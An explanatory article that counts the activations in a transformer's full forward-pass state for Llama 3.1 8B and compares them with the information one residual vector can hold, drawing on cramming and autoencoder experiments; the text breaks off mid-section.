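# The size of a transformer's full computation compared with the width of its residual stream

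## What are the residual stream and the full state of a transformer?

Almost every large language model is a transformer, a type of neural network. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation. GPT, Claude and Llama use a simplified version, the decoder-only transformer, which takes a piece of text and computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. Software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

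To produce those probabilities, the network computes a very large number of intermediate values, called activations, across every layer and every position in the text. Yet the running result at any one layer and position is a single list of numbers, whose length is the same however long the text is. Whether one such list could hold a complete record of all the activations depends heavily on what one counts, and the answer limits how fully a model could represent its own processing, even in principle. The running example is Llama 3.1 8B, a model with about eight billion weights (the numbers that training adjusts), which Meta released in 2024.

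### One token's path through the network

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) uses the unfinished sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it" to explain why context matters. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary of V entries (about 128,000 in Llama 3.1). The context length, T, is the number of tokens in the text so far. If every word here is one token, T is 8 and "it" is at the last position.

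The network looks up "it" in a table with one row for each vocabulary entry. That row is the token's first vector (an ordered list of numbers), called its embedding. The embedding's length, d, is the width of the model, which is 512 in the original transformer and 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B. The embedding of "it" is the same in every sentence, so it doesn't show whether the word refers to the chicken or the road. That information has to come from the other tokens.

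The vector goes through L layers, one after another, where L is 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. Each layer has two parts, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP).

Attention brings in material from other positions. It consists of H heads working in parallel, 32 per layer in Llama 3.1 8B. A head multiplies the vector at each position by matrices of weights to produce three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The query at "it" works like a search term, the key at "chicken" like the label on a file, and the value at "chicken" like the contents of the file. For position i and each position j up to and including i, the head computes a score:

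score(i, j) = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √dₖ

Here qᵢ is the query at position i, kⱼ is the key at position j, the dot means "multiply matching entries and add up the products", and dₖ is the length of the query and key vectors. A function called softmax turns the scores for position i into non-negative numbers that sum to 1, called attention weights. Despite the name, they are activations, because the network computes them afresh for each text. The network sets the scores for positions after i to minus infinity, which softmax turns into weights of zero, so no token receives anything from the tokens after it. The head then multiplies each value vector by its attention weight and adds the results. If "chicken" gets a weight of 0.5 and "road" 0.4, the sum is mostly a blend of those two values, which makes sense while the pronoun could still refer to either. One more matrix combines the sums from all H heads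 into a vector of width d.

The MLP, also called the feedforward layer, handles each position separately. It expands the vector into a longer list, applies a nonlinear function, and compresses the result back to width d. The entries of the longer list are the MLP activations, or neurons. In the original transformer, each MLP had 2,048 neurons for a width of 512.

Attention and the MLP each compute an output of width d and add it to the vector they receive. After the first attention step, the vector at "it" is the embedding plus the attention output. The first MLP adds its own output to that sum, and the second layer starts from the result. In current models, a normalization step rescales the vector before each part uses it, without changing its width. After layer L, the unembedding matrix converts the vector at the last position into V scores, and softmax turns these into probabilities. If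 the software then draws "was", the embedding of "was" enters at the bottom of the network, and the process repeats at position 9.

### The residual stream as a shared channel

Since every part of every layer adds its output to the same vector, one can treat the whole succession of vectors at a position as one object. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave this view the form that most interpretability researchers now use. They called the object the residual stream. At a given position its state after the last layer is simply

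final vector = embedding + all attention outputs + all MLP outputs

where the sums run over the L layers. It helps to keep two terms apart, as *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) also does. A residual vector is the list of d numbers at one position and one layer. The residual stream is the pathway as a whole, the succession of residual vectors that every layer at that position reads from and adds to.

Elhage and colleagues described the stream as a communication channel. Layers can pass results to each other only through the stream, which does no processing itself. If the MLP in layer 3 detects that a sentence is in French, layer 20 can use that fact only if layer 3 adds a pattern to the residual vector and layer 20's matrices extract it. The stream can carry many such patterns at once if they occupy different directions in the d-dimensional space. Each pattern stays in the sum until a later layer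 cancels it.

The stream has only d fully independent directions, though, so Elhage and colleagues called its dimensions "memory" or "bandwidth". They expected this bandwidth to be in very high demand, because a single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and a model has dozens of MLPs. They called the residual vector a bottleneck activation, meaning that it has fewer dimensions than the activations before and after it. An attention head can carry even fewer numbers from one position to another, because it moves only its value vector, which is often 64 or 128 numbers long.

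The additive structure follows from the architecture and holds exactly, apart from the rescaling steps. The idea that the stream's bandwidth is scarce comes from a 2021 paper by Elhage and colleagues, who inferred it from counting dimensions and did not measure how much the stream holds. As support, they reported hints that some neurons and heads read a pattern from the stream and write its negative back, as if to free the space, but noted that these components might be doing something more conditional than clearing memory. Their detailed analysis covered only toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs.

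*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) still starts from the premise that the residual stream is the only channel through which components communicate across layers and positions. Some newer designs fit this description less closely. In the networks that *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) describes, a layer can learn which earlier outputs to use, whereas a layer in a standard transformer such as Llama 3.1 8B always receives their plain sum.

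### The order of computation

The layers run from bottom to top, and this restricts what each step can use. Layer ℓ at position t works from the residual vectors that layer ℓ − 1 produced, both at position t and at all earlier positions. Through them it depends on everything further down. It has no access to anything at its own level or higher, even at positions that the network finished long ago. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, write the set of earlier states within reach as

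{(t′, ℓ′) : t′ < t and ℓ′ < ℓ}

In the example, all 32 layers have processed "it" by the time "was" enters the network, but layer 10 at "was" can use only what layers 1 to 9 computed at "it". Layer 20's output at "it" is available only from layer 21 upwards. No layer can use layer 32's output at "it", which the network discards after using it to choose the next token.

In practice, the network stores the keys and values of earlier positions in a memory called the KV cache, so it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. Each layer reads only its own entries in the cache. This restriction exists so that training can process all the positions of a text at the same time, which is possible because no layer needs its own output from an earlier position. Wang and colleagues point out that the restriction brings no such benefit during generation, when tokens come one by one.

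A very small amount of information can travel from the top of the network back to the bottom through the chosen token. The last residual vector at "it" helps select "was", which then enters the network as an embedding.

### Bits and entropy

The unit is the bit, which *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) made the basis of information theory. A device with two stable positions, such as a switch, stores one bit. N switches have 2ᴺ possible settings and store N bits. In general, a choice among n possibilities carries at most log₂ n bits, where log₂ n is the power to which one must raise 2 to get n. In Shannon's example, a teletype with 32 symbols, each symbol carries five bits because 2⁵ = 32.

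The words "at most" are there because some choices are easier to foresee than others. Shannon's measure for this is entropy. If the possibilities have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ)

Here H stands for entropy, not the number of heads. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and has a maximum of log₂ n when all n outcomes are equally likely. If a language model gives one token a probability of one half and two others a quarter each, the entropy of its next token is 1.5 bits, regardless of the size of its vocabulary.

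A token chosen from a vocabulary of V entries carries at most log₂ V bits. Llama 3.1 has about 128,000 entries, so each chosen token carries at most just under 17 bits back to the bottom of the network. The residual vector that produced the token has 4,096 numbers.

Shannon also showed that the joint entropy of two things never exceeds the sum of their separate entropies, and equals it only if the two are independent. If two switches are wired to always show the same setting, storing each setting separately takes two bits, but one bit is enough to specify both. Letters in ordinary text also depend on one another, and Shannon put the redundancy of English at roughly 50 per cent, counting only patterns within about eight letters. The same distinction applies to a neural network. Its raw count is how many numbers its state contains, or how many bits it takes to store them uncompressed, while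 its information content is how many bits it takes to identify the actual state among all those that could occur.

### The full state and a complete self-representation

The full state of a transformer is every activation it has computed for the context so far. It includes the residual vectors, the queries, keys and values, the attention weights and the MLP activations, at all L layers and all T positions. Elhage and colleagues classify these items as activations in their notation table, separate from the parameters, or weights.

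The full state excludes the weights. They stay the same from one text to the next, so they contain nothing about what the model is doing with a particular text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) note in *Speech and Language Processing* that a prompt changes the context and the activations but not the weights. Including the weights would also make the task much harder, because a vector would have to encode eight billion of them as well, and whether it could do so has little bearing on whether a model can represent its current processing.

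A complete self-representation is a vector inside the model from which every activation of the full state could be recovered. Any two different full states must therefore produce different vectors. A vector that encodes "the answer is probably Paris, and the evidence came from the second paragraph" may be accurate and useful, but it isn't a complete self-representation, because many different full states are compatible with it.

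In another respect the definition is generous, because it requires only that recovery be possible in principle for a reader who has the weights and unlimited time to compute. It does not require that the model's own layers could do the recovering, or that the model could put any of the recovered information into words.

Part of the full state has no direct connection even to the natural candidate, the residual vector that the last layer produces at the last position, which the network computes after everything else. The last layer's outputs at earlier positions never reach this vector, so a reader would have to recompute them from whatever it does contain.

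In Llama 3.1 8B, a text of 1,000 tokens produces 32,000 residual vectors at the outputs of the layers. For one vector of width d to represent the full state, it would have to represent the other 31,999, together with all the queries, keys, values, attention weights and MLP activations. But the network computes all of these numbers from the same 1,000 tokens by fixed rules, and each token carries at most 17 bits. The activations may therefore be much more like the two wired switches than like millions of independent ones.

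## How many numbers does a forward pass produce?

A forward pass is one run of the network, from the embeddings to the vocabulary scores. Counting the activations takes only arithmetic, because the architecture of a standard transformer fixes the length of every vector. Two texts with the same number of tokens therefore produce the same number of activations, whatever their content. The count is also the same whether the software feeds in a text all at once or generates it token by token with a KV cache, because the network computes the activations at each position only once.

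### A formula for each kind of activation

Each layer leaves one residual vector at each position, so the residual vectors come to L·d numbers per token.

Each of the H heads in a layer also computes a query of length dₖ, which gives L·H·dₖ numbers per token across the L layers. In most models H·dₖ equals the width d, so the queries add another L·d numbers.

In the original transformer, each head also had its own key and value, which would add 2·L·d numbers per token. Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads have separate queries but share one key and one value. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives speed and a smaller KV cache as the reasons for using it. If each layer has G key-value heads, the keys and values total 2·L·G·dₖ numbers per token.

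An MLP with m neurons produces m activations at each position, or L·m per token over all the layers.

These terms all grow in proportion to the length of the text. Attention weights grow faster, because each one belongs to a pair of positions. A head at position i has i of them, since it can't look ahead. Over a text of T tokens that adds up to 1 + 2 + … + T, or T(T + 1)/2. The eight tokens of "The chicken didn't cross the road because it" form 36 such pairs, and every head in every layer has a weight for each of them. The number of activations in the full state is therefore

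N(T) = T·L·(d + H·dₖ + 2·G·dₖ + m) + L·H·T(T + 1)/2

### The count for Llama 3.1 8B

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists the 8B model as having 32 layers, a width of 4,096, an MLP width of 14,336, and 32 heads and 8 key-value heads per layer. A copy of the model's configuration file on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, shows that queries, keys and values are each 128 numbers long and that the context can hold 131,072 tokens.

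| Activations | Formula per token | Numbers per token | Equivalent in residual vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual vectors | L·d | 131,072 | 32 |
| Queries | L·H·dₖ | 131,072 | 32 |
| Keys and values | 2·L·G·dₖ | 65,536 | 16 |
| MLP activations | L·m | 458,752 | 112 |
| Sum | | 786,432 | 192 |

(L·d equals the maximum context length by coincidence.) The MLPs account for well over half of the sum. Without grouped-query attention, the keys and values would contain as many numbers as 64 residual vectors instead of 16.

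The model has 32 × 32 = 1,024 heads in all, so the attention weights number 1,024 for each pair of positions, and the formula becomes

N(T) = 786,432·T + 512·T(T + 1)

For the eight tokens about the chicken, this gives 6.3 million numbers, of which only 36,864 are attention weights. For 1,000 tokens it gives 1.3 billion, as many as 317,125 residual vectors contain, and attention weights make up about 40 per cent of them. At 1,535 tokens they make up half. That is a short text of about 6,000 characters, at the average of 3.94 characters per token that Meta measured on a sample of English.

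A forward pass over the full context of 131,072 tokens produces 8.8 trillion attention weights and 103 billion other activations. Together these are 8.9 trillion numbers, enough to fill 2.2 billion residual vectors. Attention weights make up almost 99 per cent of the total. The first token of a text adds fewer than 800,000 numbers to the full state, while the last token of a full context adds 135 million.

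As T grows, attention weights come to outnumber the other numbers in the forward pass long before attention needs more arithmetic than everything else. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, compares the operations attention performs on pairs of positions with those used to multiply by weight matrices. For a typical design, with an MLP four times as wide as the stream, attention needs more operations only when T exceeds 8·d, which is about 33,000 tokens at a width of 4,096. Each attention weight takes relatively few operations to produce, so counting numbers makes attention look like a larger share of the processing than counting operations does.

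Engineers who train models have to do similar sums, because training adjusts the weights by working backwards through the network, which requires the activations from the forward pass. To save memory, they often keep only the residual vectors between layers and recompute everything else. Bekman, Rajbhandari and colleagues (2025), in *Arctic Long Sequence Training*, calculated how much memory this takes for the 8B model with 125,000 tokens. At two bytes per number, 125,000 × 4,096 × 32 numbers fill 30.5 gibibytes, which covers only the L·d term of the formula. The team moved these vectors out of the GPU's memory to make room for longer texts. The full state at maximum context would take 17.8 terabytes at the same precision, or the memory of more than 220 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each.

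### How many neurons share each dimension

The totals above cover a whole text. Elhage and colleagues made a narrower comparison at a single position, between the width of the stream and the number of neurons that have written to it. After ℓ layers the ratio is

neurons per dimension = ℓ·m / d

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" considers a model with 50 layers and MLPs four times as wide as the residual stream. By layer 25, the number of MLP neurons that have written to the stream is 100 times the number of its dimensions, and the same number in later layers will read from it. The paper concludes that the layers must somehow communicate "in superposition", meaning that many patterns share the same dimensions instead of having one each.

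In Llama 3.1 8B, each MLP is 3.5 times as wide as the residual stream. The combined width of the MLPs is 56 times that of the stream after 16 layers and 112 times after all 32.

In one respect, the ratio overstates how crowded the stream is. Neurons don't write to the stream individually, because each MLP first compresses its 14,336 activations into a vector of 4,096 numbers. Halfway through the layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the stream at one position is the sum of 33 vectors: the embedding, 16 attention outputs and 16 MLP outputs. For neurons, the reduction from 56 to 1 therefore happens in two steps. Each MLP compresses its activations by a factor of 3.5, and the stream then adds the 16 MLP outputs into one vector.

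In another respect the ratio is too low, because it counts only one token position. The residual vector at the last of 1,000 tokens also depends, through attention, on neurons at the 999 earlier positions. Those 1,000 tokens together have 112,000 MLP activations for every dimension of a single residual vector.

### Attention weights as separate state

At long contexts, the total depends mostly on whether it includes attention weights. The argument for leaving them out is that the queries and keys already determine them.

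A straightforward implementation of attention writes the whole table of scores to the GPU's main memory, reads it back to apply softmax, and writes out the whole table of weights. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu et al., 2022) introduced a method that never stores either table in full. It loads queries, keys and values in small blocks into the fast memory on the chip, computes the scores for one block at a time, and adds each block's contribution to the output. Along the way it keeps only a running maximum and a running sum, which are enough to compute the softmax exactly. When the attention weights are needed again during training, the software recomputes them from the queries and keys.

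In a test on a medium-sized GPT-2 model, this raised the number of arithmetic operations from 66.6 to 75.2 billion but cut the traffic to and from main memory from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes. The run took 7.3 milliseconds instead of 41.7, so recomputing the weights was much faster than storing them. Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026), in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, refine the same approach for a recent generation of Nvidia chips. Their version saves one number per row of the table, the reciprocal of the softmax denominator, for use in training.

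For a text of 131,072 tokens, most of the 8.9 trillion numbers exist only briefly and never all at once, but the network still computes every one of them. The full state includes the attention weights by definition, even though they can be computed from the queries and keys. The queries and keys can themselves be computed from the residual vectors, and those from the tokens, so excluding every number that can be computed from others would leave only the text. Without the attention weights, the total at full context falls from 8.9 trillion to 103 billion.

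TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure*, the documentation of a software library that researchers use to inspect activations, lists the raw attention scores before softmax and the attention weights after it separately. Counting both would nearly double the total at full context.

Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, counted more generously still, since they wanted to know how much memory training takes. For a single text, their formula for one layer is

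bytes per layer = T·d·(34 + 5·H·T/d)

The 34 covers everything that grows in proportion to the length of the text: 11 for attention, 19 for the MLP and 4 for the normalization steps. The second term covers the attention weights. It counts five bytes for every pair of positions because training with dropout, which randomly sets some values to zero, requires storing the weights before and after dropout and a record of which ones it removed. It also includes pairs in which a token would attend to a later one, where the weight is always zero. For GPT-3 with 2,048 tokens, Korthikanti and colleagues found that the attention term makes up 70 per cent of the activation memory. Under the rule applied to Llama above, attention weights would be about half of GPT-3's activations at that length.

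### Gated MLPs

The table for Llama counts one vector of 14,336 activations per MLP. There was little reason to count differently in the original transformer, whose MLPs had one hidden layer between two weight matrices. Llama 3, however, uses a gated design called SwiGLU. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) notes that this design has become standard in open models, including Qwen 3 and Kimi K2.

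A gated MLP has two input matrices. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Kernel Fusion for Transformers*, write out the steps:

1. One matrix turns the input into a vector called the gate.
2. The other matrix turns the same input into a second vector, the up-projection.
3. A nonlinear function acts on each entry of the gate.
4. The network multiplies the result, entry by entry, with the up-projection.
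5. An output matrix compresses the product back to width d.

The first four steps each produce a vector of width m. The count of 458,752 MLP activations per token includes only the product, which is the input to the output matrix. But the two vectors that were multiplied can't be recovered from their product. A full record of the MLP's activations would need at least the gate and the up-projection, from which the other two vectors can be computed. Counting those two instead of the product would raise the total for all activations other than attention weights from the equivalent of 192 residual vectors per token to 304. Counting all four would raise it to 528.

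The choice of how to count can reverse a comparison between designs. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), which introduced SwiGLU, cut the hidden width by a third so that the gated MLP's three matrices would have no more weights in total than the original MLP's two. The gated MLP has a third fewer activations than the original if each hidden unit is counted once, but a third more if the gate and up-projection outputs are counted separately.

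How To Scale Your Model gives the most inclusive rule of thumb. Its rough count of every intermediate result in a layer, including normalized copies and the outputs of each part, is 20·d numbers per token per layer, excluding the quadratic attention term. The equivalent figure in the table for Llama is 6·d.

### Experts, loops and parallel streams

Many of the largest current models replace the single MLP in a layer with a large set of smaller ones, called experts. A small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. In Kimi K3, an open model with a width of 7,168, the router in each such layer picks 16 of 896 experts, and two more experts process every token. According to *GC-MoE K3* (2026), each expert has a hidden width of 3,072. The experts used for a token therefore have 55,296 neurons per layer, about eight times the width of the stream. All the experts in a layer together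 have 2.8 million neurons, 385 times the width.

The lower figure is the right one for the full state. An expert that the router doesn't select for a token has weights but produces no activations for that token, though it may be active at the next one. Including idle experts would inflate the number of MLP activations about fiftyfold by counting values that were never computed. A complete record would also have to include the router's scores, 896 per layer and token, because they determine which experts ran.

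Some models apply the same layers more than once, so their listed number of layers is too low for this count. GLM-5.4, released in November 2026, runs 28 of its 78 layers twice, according to Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*. The second run produces new activations even though the weights are the same, so L should be 106.

The number of residual vectors depends on which ones are counted. The L·d term includes one per layer, at the output. TransformerLens also lists the vector between attention and the MLP, which would make two. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has four parallel streams, each 4,096 numbers wide. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) observes them at two places in each of the model's 43 layers, which gives eight times as many numbers as one 4,096-number vector per layer would. Because the four streams together make up the residual state at each place, the full computation must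 be compared with a width of 16,384.

### How far the choices move the total

For Llama 3.1 8B, which has no experts, loops or parallel streams, the choices that remain concern attention and the gated MLPs.

| What counts | 1,000 tokens | 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All terms, with one vector per MLP | 1.3 billion | 8.9 trillion |
| All terms, with four vectors per MLP | 2.7 billion | 9.1 trillion |
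| All terms, plus the raw attention scores | 1.8 billion | 17.7 trillion |
| All terms except attention weights | 786 million | 103 billion |
| Keys and values only | 66 million | 8.6 billion |

Counting four vectors per MLP doubles the total at 1,000 tokens but adds only 2 per cent at full context, where the total depends almost entirely on how attention is counted.

The last row, the contents of the KV cache, is the strictest count with a practical meaning. Keys and values make up only a twelfth of the numbers in the per-token sum, but they still contain as many numbers as 16,000 residual vectors for a 1,000-token text, or 2.1 million such vectors at full context.

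## How much information can one residual vector hold?

Llama 3.1 8B normally stores each of the 4,096 numbers in a residual vector in 16 bits. The number format alone therefore sets a ceiling. With b bits per number, a vector of width d carries at most

d × b = 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, convert this ceiling into tokens. At log₂ V bits for each arbitrary token, one vector can specify at most

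(d × b) / log₂ V

tokens, which is about 3,860 for Llama 3.1 8B.

This upper limit is the number of bits used to store the vector, 16 for each number, and doesn't depend on what the network has learned. Storing the same vector in 32-bit numbers would double the limit without adding anything to what the vector represents in the model.

### Noise and shared dimensions

A bit in the vector affects the model's output only if it changes what the layers that read the vector compute. If two vectors differ only in the last digit of one number, the model will usually produce the same next token from both, and rounding errors elsewhere can be larger than that difference.

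Shannon's 1948 paper also covers this case. If a number carries a signal of average power S, and random noise of power N with a bell-shaped distribution adds to it, the number can carry at most

½ log₂(1 + S/N) bits

One bit requires a signal three times as powerful as the noise, and sixteen bits would require one about four billion times as powerful. The disturbances inside a transformer are mostly not random, so the formula is only an illustration, but it shows how quickly noise makes a number's last digits useless.

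A model's weights similarly store little more information when their numerical precision increases. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) describes training models on random sequences, whose exact information content is known, and enlarging the dataset until the amount memorized stopped growing. Training at higher precision raised that amount only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

Superposition, in which many patterns share the same dimensions, doesn't raise this limit either, because every combination of patterns still has to be one of the 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ vectors that the format allows. A space of 4,096 dimensions can hold only 4,096 directions that are exactly perpendicular to one another, but more than a billion that are within six degrees of perpendicular. The extra directions give the model more patterns to choose from, but nearly perpendicular patterns interfere slightly, so a layer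 can read them reliably only when few are present at once. If 40 out of a million possible patterns are present, specifying which ones takes about 640 bits.

### Cramming a text into one vector

To find out how much a vector can carry in practice, Kuratov and colleagues tried to store whole texts in one. They kept a trained model's weights fixed and put a single extra vector in front of the text, in place of a token's embedding. The vector starts out random, and an optimizer adjusts its d numbers in up to 5,000 steps to raise the probability that the model gives to each token of the text. If this succeeds, the vector makes the model write out the text. Every text needs its own vector, and finding one took 10 to 20 minutes on a GPU for the larger models and longer texts.

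The team used three kinds of text:

- passages from old books, which the models had probably seen in training
- fan fiction published after October 2024, which they had not
- random sequences of words from a list of 100,000, which are very hard to predict.

A length counted as a success if the model predicted more than 99 per cent of the tokens correctly. The test used teacher forcing, so the model always received the correct earlier tokens, even where it had predicted them wrongly.

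By this standard, Llama 3.1 8B could reproduce 1,568 tokens of a book from one vector. The result for fan fiction was the same, so memorization of the books during training doesn't explain it. For random words, the maximum was 792 tokens.

The lower figure for random words doesn't mean that the vector held half as much. Kuratov and colleagues also measured the information gain:

information gain = H(text) − H(text, given the vector)

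The gain is the number of bits the model needs to specify the text by itself, minus the number it still needs when given the vector. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gain was 4,866 bits on books and 4,541 bits on random words. Fewer random words fit in the vector because each one takes more bits to specify.

The limit was the same for texts of every length. The vector could reproduce any text that needed fewer bits than the model's limit. When a text needed more, the vector reduced the number of bits needed by a fixed amount. The table gives bits per dimension, which is the information gain divided by the width. Pythia is an older series of open research models.

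| Model | Width | Longest book passage (tokens) | Longest random sequence (tokens) | Information gain on books (bits) | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 768 | 80 | 65 | 396 | 0.52 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 160 | 139 | 793 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,048 | 512 | 316 | 2,120 | 1.04 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3,072 | 1,024 | 460 | 3,292 | 1.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 1,568 | 792 | 4,866 | 1.19 |

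Pythia 1.4B and Llama 3.2 1B have equally wide vectors, but the Llama vector carries more than twice as much information. Kuratov and colleagues suggest that better training explains the gap between older and newer models. They also conclude that the 8B Llama model uses the same space much better than the 3B model, but most of that difference arises because they list the two widths as equal. The 3B model is narrower, at 3,072 numbers, a figure that Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) also use in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*.

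Capacity grows almost in proportion to the number of vectors. With 16 vectors, Llama 3.2 1B reproduced 7,168 tokens, a little less than 16 times its maximum with one vector.

### About 1.2 bits out of 16

For Llama 3.1 8B, an information gain of 4,866 bits is about 1.2 bits per dimension, or 7 per cent of what the number format allows. Kuratov and colleagues report a higher figure for the share of capacity used, 28 per cent, because they count tokens instead of bits. They divide the number of extra tokens that the model predicts correctly because of the vector, 1,094 on average for books, by the theoretical maximum of about 3,860.

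The two figures differ because the maximum assumes that every token needs 17 bits from the vector, while the extra tokens need only about 4.4 bits each. The model's predictions of English text supply the rest. For example, if the model already gives the correct token a probability of one in eight but gives another token a higher probability, the vector has to contribute only three bits to make the correct token certain. The token-based measure still counts this as a whole token. The 7 per cent figure is the right one for comparing a vector's capacity with the information content of the full state, because that content is also measured in bits.

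Some of the unused capacity goes to duplicates, because different vectors can produce the same text. Kuratov and colleagues compressed the same 64-token texts several times from different random starting points, and the resulting vectors pointed in very different directions. Points on the straight line between two vectors for the same text often failed to reproduce it. If 2ᵏ different vectors all produce the same text, k bits of the format only distinguish between those vectors.

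Kuratov and colleagues wanted to know how much text a model could retrieve from a single position in its input. The method doesn't save disk space, because a vector for Llama 3.1 8B takes up 8,192 bytes, which is more than the uncompressed text it reproduces.

### The last one per cent

Vectors can meet the 99 per cent threshold even when the model fails to reproduce most of the text when it generates freely. In free generation, the model continues from its own output, so a mistake in the first word can throw off everything after it. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Progressive Cramming* (2026) and found that the errors were concentrated at the very beginning. One set of vectors for Llama 3.1 8B reached 99.1 per cent accuracy under teacher forcing, but the model got the first two tokens wrong every time and reproduced only 0.4 per cent of the text in free generation.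 Another set reached 99.96 per cent under teacher forcing but averaged only 40 per cent in free generation.

Progressive cramming avoids this by lengthening the text one token at a time:

1. The optimizer finds a vector that makes the model produce the first token.
2. It adds the next token and continues from the vector it already has, until the model gets every token right.
3. It repeats the second step until it can no longer reach 100 per cent within a fixed number of steps.

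On 50 book passages, this gave an average of 1,438 perfectly reproduced tokens for Llama 3.1 8B, with a standard deviation of 380. The information gain was 4,391 bits, or 1.07 bits per dimension, so the stricter standard lowers the capacity only slightly. The optimizer also tended to need more steps to add tokens to which the model had previously assigned lower probability (a rank correlation of 0.59), which supports measuring capacity in bits.

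The paper's main results list 100 per cent accuracy in free generation, but an appendix reports that ordinary generation from these vectors was only 68.5 per cent accurate for Llama 3.1 8B. The optimizer stops as soon as the correct token is barely ahead of the runner-up. During free generation, the GPU processes sequences of different lengths than it did during optimization, so it adds numbers in a different order. This changes the last digits of the scores, which is enough to put the runner-up ahead when the two are close.

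Tarasov and colleagues tried requiring the correct token to lead by a clear margin and giving extra weight to tokens that fell short. Together, these changes raised free-generation accuracy to 100 per cent but reduced the average length to 700 tokens. The researchers prefer to make generation use exactly the same arithmetic as optimization, which should not reduce capacity. That is reasonable for an experiment, but 700 tokens is a more realistic figure for a vector that has to survive ordinary rounding differences.

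When the optimizer also had to keep the activations in the first four layers close to their normal values, the average rose to 1,795 tokens and 5,605 bits, or nearly 1.4 bits per dimension. A search can fail even when a suitable vector exists, so all these results are lower limits on what the model can read from a vector under the conditions of each test.

### Damage to other abilities

Tarasov and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to test whether a crammed vector holds a good summary of the text that the model can use for other tasks. For each question, they crammed the opening text into a vector and put the vector in front of the original text, which the model could still read in full. Even so, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 62 to 41 per cent on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short passage, and from 64 to 43 per cent on ARC-Easy, a set of school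 science questions. Guessing would give 25 per cent on either.

The damage was greater when the model had to write an answer. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, Llama 3.1 8B normally scored 63 per cent after seeing five worked examples. With the examples compressed into a vector and the question left as text, it scored 48 per cent. When the vector encoded the question as well, the model produced no valid answers. A random vector in the same place had almost no effect, so an unfamiliar input alone doesn't explain the damage.

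To find the cause, the team prevented later positions from attending to the crammed vector in selected layers. Blocking attention in the first several layers restored normal accuracy on HellaSwag but left the model unable to reproduce the text. Attention to the vector was strongest in the late layers, yet blocking it in any one of them made little difference. The same early interactions therefore seem to let the model reproduce the text and to harm its performance on other tasks.

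Tarasov and colleagues conclude that cramming can work through "brittle steering", in which the vector pushes the model into producing a particular sequence without giving it information that it can use flexibly. The MMLU result fits this description, but this is partly expected, because the optimization rewarded only recitation. The experiments show that reproducing a text from a vector is no evidence that the model can reason with its contents, but they don't show that a vector with this much information must be unusable.

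Brittle steering would be enough for a complete self-representation, which only has to make recovery possible, but not for a model that had to use the representation while doing something else.

### The reader's share of the capacity

How much a vector carries also depends on the network that reads it. Tarasov and colleagues cut several models down to their first few layers, retrained them briefly to repair the damage and repeated the cramming experiment. Llama 3.1 8B used a vector of 4,096 numbers in every case, but it could reproduce 97 tokens with one layer, 184 with two, 400 with four and 1,438 with all 32.

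Capacity also increased with width. The team reduced three SmolLM2 models to eight layers each. At widths of 576, 960 and 2,048, the models reproduced 42, 85 and 429 tokens, so a 3.6-fold increase in width came with a tenfold increase in capacity. The team's explanation is that a wider vector stores more of the code and a deeper network is better at decoding it.

Models usually reproduce more tokens when they use more layers. Tarasov and colleagues describe this effect as consistent in every model family, but their results contain an exception. The largest SmolLM2 model reproduced 455 tokens with eight layers and only 335 with all 24.

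The model may be able to extract less information from a residual vector higher up in the network, because fewer layers remain to process it. In Llama 3.1 8B, a crammed vector enters at the bottom, where all 32 layers can work on it, while a vector at the output of layer 20 has only 12 layers left above it. A reader outside the model, with the exact digits and unlimited time, is limited only by the 65,536 bits of the number format.

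### Vectors that the model writes itself

The main weakness of the cramming evidence is that an outside optimizer, not a model, produced the vectors. It made thousands of small adjustments to each one, with the target text available throughout, and inserted them at the input. A layer in the middle of a computation produces its output in a single step. Systems that learn to compress text into vectors without a separate search for each text do far worse, typically storing no more than about ten tokens per vector without loss, according to Kuratov and colleagues. Cramming shows that a vector can deliver almost 5,000 bits to Llama 3.1 8B, but it doesn't show that the model could produce a vector holding that much.

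Cho and colleagues studied vectors that a model actually writes. They ran 262,144 passages through Llama 3.2 1B and collected the residual vectors at tokens 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, doubling up to 1,024. For each layer and position, they trained a binary autoencoder, a small network that translates a vector into a list of zeros and ones and back. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but penalizes entropy, so the network learns to use as few bits as it can. The sum of the individual bits' entropies estimates how much the vectors vary between passages.

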